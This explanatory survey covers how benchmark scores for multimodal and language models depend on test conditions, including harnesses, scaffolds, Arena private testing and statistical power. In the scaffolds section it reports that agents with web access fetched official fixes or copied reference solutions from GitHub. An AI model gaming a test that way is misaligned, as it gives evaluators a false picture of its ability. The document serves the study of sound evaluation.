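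### Questions about images, without the images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and researchers can test how much the picture matters by leaving it out. The models still do well without it on many benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. *DatBench* (2026) queried 27 models without images and found that over 70% of the examples in its "General" category could be answered that way.

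*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of general and medical images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description. When they were told that there was no image and asked to guess, their accuracy fell markedly. Accuracy without images therefore depends on the prompt, so these scores aren't comparable between papers that use different prompts.

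Such figures need a chance baseline. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 31% of its accuracy (25/80). *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Coincidence could explain most of these matches, because comparing answers given with the image to answers given without it on unrelated questions produced a match rate of 17.0%.

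Models can answer questions blind, without the visual input, for at least two reasons. Some questions can be answered from general knowledge, and others follow patterns that give the answer away. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looks for such patterns by training a model on the text of part of a benchmark and testing it on the rest. This training raised one small model's blind accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates. It helped little on MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions blind, so general knowledge is the more likely explanation there.

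A model can top a multimodal leaderboard by using patterns in the text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A record score on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a system can read an X-ray. The result doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays, however, because the small model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own questions.

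The image alone may also give away the answer. Some benchmarks test whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes two such tests in which a simple classifier perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, using only the text in one and only the image in the other. To check for such shortcuts, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, includes one test without the image and another without the question.

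Not every benchmark has this weakness. The models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) lost 34 to 61 points on its basic questions when the image was missing.

When some of a benchmark's questions can be answered without the images, a newer model can set a record just by having a better language component. Suppose model A scores 80% with images and 62% without, while the older model B scores 72% and 50%. A leads by 8 points, but images add 18 points to A's score and 22 to B's. B's larger gain doesn't prove that it uses images better, because A had less room to improve. A gained 47% of the points it lacked without images, and B gained 44%. A clearer comparison would use only questions that neither model can answer without the images.

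### Nineteen fusion methods under one protocol

Most of these tests examine one system at a time. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) asked whether a family of published fusion methods improves on a simple method. They reimplemented 19 late-fusion methods and ran them on nine datasets, which had between 2 and 23 modalities and ranged in size from 2,199 video clips to the health data of 488,131 people.

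The Simple Baseline for Multimodal Learning (SimBaMM) passes each modality through its own encoder and converts the outputs to vectors of equal length. A transformer then processes the vectors together, skipping any missing modality, and a final layer gives the answer. The main comparisons use a version in which each modality contributes a single vector. The 19 methods add other components, such as ways to exchange information between modalities or to stop one modality from dominating the training.

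Rheude and colleagues used the same encoders for every method on a given dataset and split the data into five folds, with no person in more than one. They tuned SimBaMM for 500 runs to find good general settings, then tuned each of the other methods for another 100 runs, starting from those settings.

To combine the results, they fitted a statistical model that estimates how two methods would compare on a new dataset. The model distinguishes three outcomes: the first method wins by more than one percentage point, the second does, or the difference is within one point either way, which they consider too small to matter (the region of practical equivalence). Each figure below is the probability that the outcome is the most likely of the three. The last column comes from a separate comparison with the best unimodal baseline on each dataset.

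| Method | SimBaMM better | Practically equal | Method better | Method better than best single modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Mamba | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| MMPareto | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| MulT | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| ARL | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| AUG | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| DGL | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

No other method had more than a 0.30 probability of beating SimBaMM, and several were almost certainly worse. SimBaMM had only a 0.53 probability of beating the best single modality.

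Coupled Mamba has an estimated average advantage of 0.6 points over SimBaMM, so whether it counts as better depends on which differences are too small to matter. The probability that it is better rises to 0.64 if differences under half a point are treated as negligible, and drops to 0.04 if the threshold is two points. A user who cares about half a point might prefer it, but it is slow. On one hospital dataset, one pass through the training data took 254 seconds, against 12 for the single-vector SimBaMM, though both have about 95 million parameters. IMDer, a method for handling missing modalities, took 204 seconds and about 37 times as much computation. MulT needs a separate component for every ordered pair of modalities, or 506 for 23 modalities, and it ran out of memory.

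The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table gives accuracy as a percentage, except for UK Biobank, a long-term study of volunteers' health. The UK Biobank task was to predict who would die within ten years, and the score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a person who died above one who survived, so guessing scores 50. The last column shows the highest score among 16 complex methods, leaving out the three for missing data. Because it takes the best of 16, that column somewhat overstates how well complex methods perform.

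| Dataset | Modalities | Best single modality | SimBaMM | Best complex method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 23 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 80.5 |
| CREMA-D | 2 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 3 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| CMU-MOSI | 3 | 40.8 | 32.3 | 35.8 |

On UK Biobank and CREMA-D, the added inputs helped by 4 to 6 points even with the simple baseline, and more elaborate fusion added at most another point. On CMU-MOSI, scored here as a seven-class task, every multimodal method did worse than text alone. A multimodal model could in principle ignore the sound and video and match the text model, so the problem must lie in training. Perhaps 2,199 clips are too few, or the common protocol kept these methods from performing at their best.

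Rheude and colleagues also surveyed the experiments in recent papers on multimodal methods. They found that 82% of the papers included unimodal baselines, but these hadn't been tuned as the proposed methods had. Only 21% of the papers showed error bars and 11% used cross-validation. None met the survey's criteria for hyperparameter tuning or statistical significance.

### AUG and the CREMA-D split

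AUG shows how such habits can produce an apparent record. It uses boosting, which adds classifiers to correct the errors of earlier ones. Its creators presented it in a talk at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported that it beat a broad range of multimodal methods. They ran every analysis outside the main results tables on a single dataset, CREMA-D.

CREMA-D has no official split, although its repository tells users not to put the same actor in both the training and test data. The AUG experiments used a split from an earlier paper that did not separate actors. That split also had no validation set, so the experiments used the test set to choose which version of the trained model to report. Accuracy fluctuates during training, partly by chance, so choosing the version with the highest test accuracy inflates the reported score.

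Rheude and colleagues separated the actors, added a validation set and tuned both methods. AUG still improved the video part of the model, but SimBaMM now matched or exceeded AUG overall. In the main experiments, SimBaMM scored 67.2% and AUG 61.1%. To check that they had treated AUG fairly, they tried its original final layer, a different optimiser and a full search of its settings except the encoders. None of these changed the conclusion.

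They found the same faults in the official code for two other methods, DGL and ARL. With actors separated between splits and a validation set in place, accuracy on CREMA-D fell from 77.5% to 67.3% for DGL and from 76.6% to 65.9% for ARL. These drops of about 10 points come from the change in experimental conditions.

Unimodal baselines on CREMA-D vary even more between papers. *MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025), which proposes a way to balance how fast a model learns from each modality, reports 60.7% for video alone, while Rheude and colleagues report 31.9%. The two papers' audio baselines are only about a point apart (61.9% and 60.8%). *MILES* gives the proportions of its data split but doesn't mention separating the actors, and a video model could exploit familiar faces if the same actors appear in the training and test data. Different encoders or image processing might also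 explain the gap.

### How far the negative result reaches

Rheude and colleagues studied only late fusion. They left out early fusion, vision-language models and systems that rely on large-scale multimodal pretraining, so their result has little bearing on today's best-known multimodal systems. They also had to adapt methods built for two particular modalities to work with any number, which may have weakened some of them. One design, LMF, did no better than guessing on UK Biobank because multiplying 23 vectors together drove its values towards zero. This limitation of LMF wouldn't matter to someone with two modalities.

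The strongest objection to the comparison is the uneven tuning. SimBaMM had five times as many runs as any other method had of its own, and the others started from settings that suited SimBaMM. The full search for AUG answers this objection only for AUG. Results from the corrected official code are also somewhat reassuring, because DGL scored 67.3% with it and 67.2% in Rheude and colleagues' own version. ARL scored 65.9% with the corrected code but 63.2% in their version, so the reimplementation may have lowered its score by a few points on this dataset.

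### MultiBench++ and its 25 first places

In *MULTIBENCH++*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They extended MultiBench, a 2021 collection of multimodal datasets with shared code, to 37 datasets from fields such as satellite imaging and medicine. They compared eleven fusion designs and report that their own algorithms came first on 25 of the 37 datasets.

"Their own algorithms" are six designs, compared with five older ones. If all eleven were equally good, one of the six would come first on about 20 datasets by chance. The six came first on 25, including three ties, but the best of them beat the best older design by more than one percentage point of accuracy on only eight datasets. Comparing one new design with one old one is fairer. CACF, which had the most first places, beat simple joining of features on 22 datasets, lost on 14 and tied on one.

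Some of the eight larger wins were measured on few test items. On the glaucoma dataset GAMMA, the 1.9-point lead corresponds to little more than one of the 70 test patients. On a set of 61 tumour samples, the lead was 2.2 points, but the winning design's score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 6.2. The clearest win is on Houston2013, a land-cover dataset with over 12,000 test items, where CACF scored 83.7% and the best older design 79.7%. Both scores varied by less than half a point between seeds. However, Xue and colleagues used the Houston2013 test set for validation because the official split has no validation set. They did the same on eight other datasets. This affects all eleven designs, so it doesn't necessarily favour the new ones, but it makes the scores less reliable.

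Tuning may explain more of the disagreement than statistics. Each design had ten tuning runs, which varied the learning rate, the optimiser and one other training setting. That seems too few for some designs. On a dataset of captioned bird photographs, simply joining the features scored 77.9%, while two of the older transformer designs scored 2.9% and 1.8%, and cross-attention fusion, one of the six new designs, scored 21.1%. Scores this low look like failed training, which makes a baseline easy to beat.

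The two studies also disagree less than their summaries suggest, because several of the six "new" designs are simple. Logit summation adds the outputs of separate classifiers and has no fusion parameters. It came first on five datasets, including the largest win overall, 5.4 points on indoor scenes. Another design passes each modality through its own encoder and then through a shared transformer, much as SimBaMM does, and came first on four. A third, TMC, dates from 2022 and was one of the baselines for Usama and Jung's EMT-DS. Xue and colleagues report no unimodal baselines, so we can't tell from their results how much the added inputs contributed.

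Both studies could therefore be right. A well-trained simple design may beat poorly trained older ones on many datasets, and more elaborate designs may still add little to it. The results on Houston2013 suggest that elaborate fusion sometimes helps, particularly for kinds of data that Rheude and colleagues didn't test. The studies share only two datasets, the Chinese video collections CH-SIMS and CH-SIMS v2, and their results on these can't be compared directly because Rheude and colleagues report accuracy over five classes, while Xue and colleagues report the average squared error of a numerical sentiment score.

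## Why can two scores on the same language-model benchmark differ for reasons other than the model?

Most people who test a language model take one that is already trained, give it a benchmark's questions and score the answers. If two testers get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the cause is usually a difference in test procedure, such as the wording of the prompt, the rule for extracting the answer from the model's output or the software that runs the model. Readers can learn very little about that procedure from the benchmark's name alone.

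### The two MMLU scores of LLaMA 65B

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains the gap. Its staff ran eight models through three harnesses. A harness is the software that sends a benchmark's questions to a model and scores the answers. The three were the original code by MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. All three used the same multiple-choice questions, with five worked examples before each.

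The prompts differed slightly. The HELM and EleutherAI prompts had "Question:" before the question. The EleutherAI prompt also had "Choices:" before the options and left out an opening line that named the subject.

The scoring rules differed more. Suppose that the right answer is B and that a model produces these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Probability of the option's text after the letter | Product |
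|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| B (correct) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| "The" | 0.30 | | |

- The original code compares the four letters and ignores all other tokens. B has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
- HELM takes the token that the model would actually write. That is "The", so the answer is wrong.
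- EleutherAI's harness, as it then was, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. A wins by 0.18 to 0.15, so the answer is wrong again.

The percentages for four of the eight models show how much this mattered:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
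| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on every model, probably because the models had learned from the worked examples to reply with a letter. Under EleutherAI's harness, LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower than under the original code, but GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7 points higher, so no fixed correction could convert scores between the two. The harness also reversed the ranking of LLaMA 65B and Falcon-40B, with LLaMA 65B ahead by 7.8 points under the original code and behind by 3.9 under EleutherAI's.

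Hugging Face didn't measure how much of the gap came from the prompts and how much from the scoring. A user on the leaderboard's forum reported, in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, that a tokenisation fault in the harness had lowered the LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average. The harness's maintainers later changed its MMLU test to match the original code, so even the label "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" can refer to two different tests.

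Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and gives Google's Gemini Ultra as an example.

### Settings for models that write out their reasoning

Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so their scores can depend on more settings. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Another setting, top_p, excludes the least probable tokens.

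*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Where the settings were known, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some developers averaged scores over 64 attempts at each problem, while others made only one attempt.

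Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested up to nine small models while varying these conditions. The table gives the largest changes they report, in percentage points:

| What changed | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Harness | 4.5 |

These are the largest changes, and typical ones were smaller. The 4.5-point difference between harnesses may be due to chance, since it amounts to four answers out of 90 (three runs on 30 problems), and the other model tested this way scored the same in both. Scores also fell when a low output limit cut off some answers before the model had finished, and when models trained to follow instructions were tested without the formatting they had seen in training.

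Published gains were often no larger than these effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran a group of models under one protocol, with ten seeds for each small test. Several were versions of R1-Distill 1.5B that had been trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The reported gains for three of these, the Open-RS models, were 10 to 15 points on tests including AIME. In the re-run, R1-Distill scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and the Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, also trained from R1-Distill, did improve, to 37.0%, and it kept its lead on the following year's problems.

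The paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning yields only modest improvements, which fits the models derived from R1-Distill better than the others. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, three reinforcement-learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to between 76% and 80%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version still scored higher, at 82.9%.

### Number of attempts and reasoning budget

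A benchmark can count a task as solved if the model succeeds on a single attempt, on at least one of several, or on all of them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt. It scores 60% with one attempt. With three attempts, it scores 94% (1 − 0.4³) if one success is enough and 22% (0.6³) if all three must succeed. In practice, the three scores are closer together because the model solves some tasks on every attempt and others on none.

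Making several attempts at each task also raises a score less when the reference answers aren't used to select the best one. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, using the reference answers to pick the best of three runs on each task added 4.5 points to GPT-5.6 Terra's score. Combining the three runs without the reference answers added at most 0.5 points.

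Many models also have a setting for how long they should reason, and its effect depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that counts a task only if all three attempts succeed, tried three budgets:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 34.2% | 55.9% |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini by 25.5 points on the low budget and 4.3 on the high one. A paper that copied Gemini's low-budget score and compared it with its own model's high-budget score could show a gain of over 20 points from the difference in budget alone.

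More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train other language models, found that high effort raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8 to 17.8, but GPT-5.1 Codex-Max scored best at medium effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of agent tests.

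A model may also use far less than its stated reasoning budget. In *ReasonLab* (2026), turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4 on multiple-choice questions. Raising the budget eightfold then added at most 2.1 points for any of four model families. In one setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of their budget, so a larger one could hardly have changed their answers.

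### Scaffolds and tools

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold (or harness), which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that let the model carry out a task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when only the scaffold changed. A scaffold that included worked examples widened the gap between two Claude models from one task to three. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score also rose from 73.3% to 86.7% in a repeat of one test with nothing changed, so some of the apparent scaffold effects could be ordinary variation between runs.

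Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models with three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a real fault in a Python project and hidden tests check the fix. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when the scaffold was changed and when the same scaffold was rerun. On a larger set, with four of the models, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

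The scaffold OpenCode did unusually badly with Qwen3.8-27B, scoring 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that has hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hardest tasks. A gain measured with one model is therefore poor evidence that a scaffold is generally better. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference due to neither the model nor the scaffold's design.

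Public leaderboards make it hard to separate the model's effect on a score from the scaffold's. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that 93 of the 111 models in the SWE-bench Verified records appear in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore also analysed the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlap. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The scaffold's share is very uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The shares also depend on how much the tested models differ, so the scaffold will account for more of the variation when the models are nearly equal in ability.

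Internet access can affect scores more than the choice of scaffold, because the projects in these benchmarks and their fixes are public. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix in 71% of attempts, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. A score obtained with open web access may therefore partly measure how well a model searches for the answer.

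### A developer's score and an outsider's

A developer's published score can differ from an independent one because the test conditions differ. Reiter (2025) reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter accuses OpenAI of adjusting the test to favour its model, in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. Both scores may be accurate measurements of o1 under different conditions.

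A developer's test conditions can be stricter than the official ones. Anthropic found that its own set-up for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, could stop a program for briefly exceeding its memory limit. The official leaderboard's set-up tolerates such peaks, so the same agent could fail a task in Anthropic's set-up and pass it in the leaderboard's.

The company that serves a model can also affect its score. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced a set of zero scores for the model Pythia in *Every Eval Ever*, a shared repository of results, to empty responses. Their own copy of the model answered the same questions, some of them correctly.

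### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some providers can also get more attempts at a benchmark than others. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a rating only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

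To measure the advantage of being able to choose among several ratings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a provider who may pick the higher of two ratings benefits from such chance differences.

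The two sides disagree widely about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena replies that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread. It estimates a gain of 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades as new votes arrive. The estimates differ partly because the simulated variants differ in real quality, whereas LMArena's estimate counts only luck.

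By a rough calculation, luck adds a modest amount to the best variant's rating. If the margins of about ±20 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, so the best of ten equally good variants would be rated about 15 points too high on average. Much larger gains would have to come from finding a variant that voters really prefer.

LMArena considers private testing of model variants a benefit, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But this testing makes comparisons less reliable, because a provider who chooses among 27 variants by their ratings is using the test to make design decisions, much as the AUG experiments did on CREMA-D, while a rival who submitted one model had no such choice. LMArena answers that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that Cohere itself tested nine in 2025. However, Singh and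 colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that many of these laboratories didn't know they could run such tests.

Willison, a software developer who followed the dispute, was disappointed that the Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores. LMArena has since made plans to mark a rating as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes if the provider tested more than ten variants at once. New votes will remove the effect of luck on the rating, but the provider will still benefit from having used the Arena to choose the variant.

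Providers also receive different amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total, and that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

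### The best set-up or the same one?

One remedy is to test every model under identical conditions. Another is to let each model use the conditions that suit it. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks, so their percentages show what each choice would report:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
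| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 91.6 |

Inkling comes last in every column, but it trails Kimi K3 by 11.9 points in Pi and by 6.1 in OpenCode. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 swap ranks in Pi, though the gap between them there is only 0.6 points, or about four tasks.

Testing two models in the same set-up measures the effect of swapping one for the other, but only in that set-up, which may suit one model much better. Giving each model its own best set-up shows what it can achieve when users configure it well. A company choosing a product will usually care more about this, and about what the configuration costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different scaffolds, and the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

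Comparing models by their best scores is fair only if every model gets the same amount of search over configurations, preferably on tasks outside the test. Otherwise the developer who tried the most configurations has an advantage, as with the unevenly tuned fusion methods. As a compromise, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks.

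Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own tests with consistent settings across models. But for an index that combines many benchmarks, it takes each model's highest score across reasoning efforts and providers, because the index is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do.

Rankings are also more reliable for complete systems than for the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up if the test were repeated with similar tasks and, for rankings of models, with other scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from testing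 too few scaffolds.

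## How large must a gap be to count as an improvement?

Two methods tested under identical conditions will usually get different scores even if neither is better, because every score depends partly on chance. A gap is evidence of improvement only if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The size required depends on the number of test items, how much scores vary between runs, and how many comparisons the researchers made. A significance test accounts only for chance, so it can't remove the effect of differences in test conditions.

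### Where chance enters

A test set is a sample of the questions that its creators could have asked. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. With another sample of 100 questions, each total could easily change by five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise. Language models add prediction noise, because they may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME'24. Those runs give a steadier score on its 30 problems but don't show how the model would do on 30 others.

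Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove prediction noise either. For *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems. In the second run, it seemed to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six, mainly because the server handled many requests at once. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

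Training adds further variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the sources of this variation on five tasks by changing one source at a time. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the network's random initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published state-of-the-art result to the next.

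Many researchers repeat training with only the initial weights changed, which misses the largest source of variation in results. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying all the sources at once. In their tests, 100 runs took 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for settings in every run. Searching once and varying everything else took 21 hours and was still much more reliable than varying only the initial weights.

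Differences between training runs can cause more variation than the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report. Xu and colleagues counted how many problems a model stopped solving for each one it newly solved after a form of self-training. This ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds, so the method could look helpful or harmful depending on the run.

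### One gap, two tests

Suppose a new method scores 82% and an old one 80% on the same 1,000 items. If we know only these totals, we have to treat them as two independent samples:

$$z = \frac{0.82 - 0.80}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000} + \dfrac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000}}} = \frac{0.020}{0.0175} \approx 1.1$$

By convention, a difference is significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens 5% of the time when two methods are equally good. The z for this gap is well below 1.96.

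Now suppose we also have both methods' answers to every item. Both are right on 780 items and wrong on 160. On the other 60, only the new method is right 40 times and only the old one 20 times. A paired comparison called McNemar's test uses just these 60 items. If the methods were equally good, the disagreements should split about evenly:

$$z = \frac{40 - 20}{\sqrt{40 + 20}} \approx 2.6$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The gap is still two points, but the evidence is much stronger because the methods agree on most items and those items no longer add noise.

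The totals alone can't tell us how often the methods disagree. All of these splits are consistent with 82% and 80%:

| Only the new method right | Only the old method right | z |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.4 |
| 164 | 144 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 180 | 1.0 |

We would expect a split of 164 to 144 if the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, so it gives the same z as the totals. Real methods tend to fail on the same hard items, so a test based on totals usually understates the evidence. A researcher who copies a total from an earlier paper doesn't have the item-level results that would show this overlap.

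If the old method was tested on different items, its results can't be paired with the new method's. Wang compares this to exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. A ten-point gap would be more convincing if both scores came from the same exam.

Wang shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves about half of them, a lead must be about 11 points to be significant if only the total scores are known. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

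Even a paired test on items compares only two trained models, which Reimers and Gurevych showed is poor evidence about the methods behind them. Reported error margins may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would reduce the z of 2.6 to about 1.5 or less.

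### Tests too small for the gains they measure

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest gain that would give 80% power on each task in GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. The gains are in percentage points:

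| Task | Test items | Smallest gain with 80% power | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used those that did to predict the power of each comparison. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons would have had adequate power. They also estimated that a comparison on a translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point.

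Low power can hide real improvements, and it exaggerates the ones that reach significance. Card and colleagues imagine two dialogue systems, A and B, with 65% of all users preferring B. If researchers ask 25 people, the result is significant in B's favour only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose B, which happens about 30% of the time. Every such result therefore overstates B's true lead. If only significant results get published, the published record will overstate it too.

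Language-model leaderboards also include gaps too small for their benchmarks to detect reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked 40 paired comparisons from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. A comparison was "unresolved" if the benchmark had too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the size observed. All seven gaps of up to two points were unresolved, as were four of the ten between two and five points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. These figures suggest a rough guide for similar tests, but the necessary gap also depends on how similar the models are.

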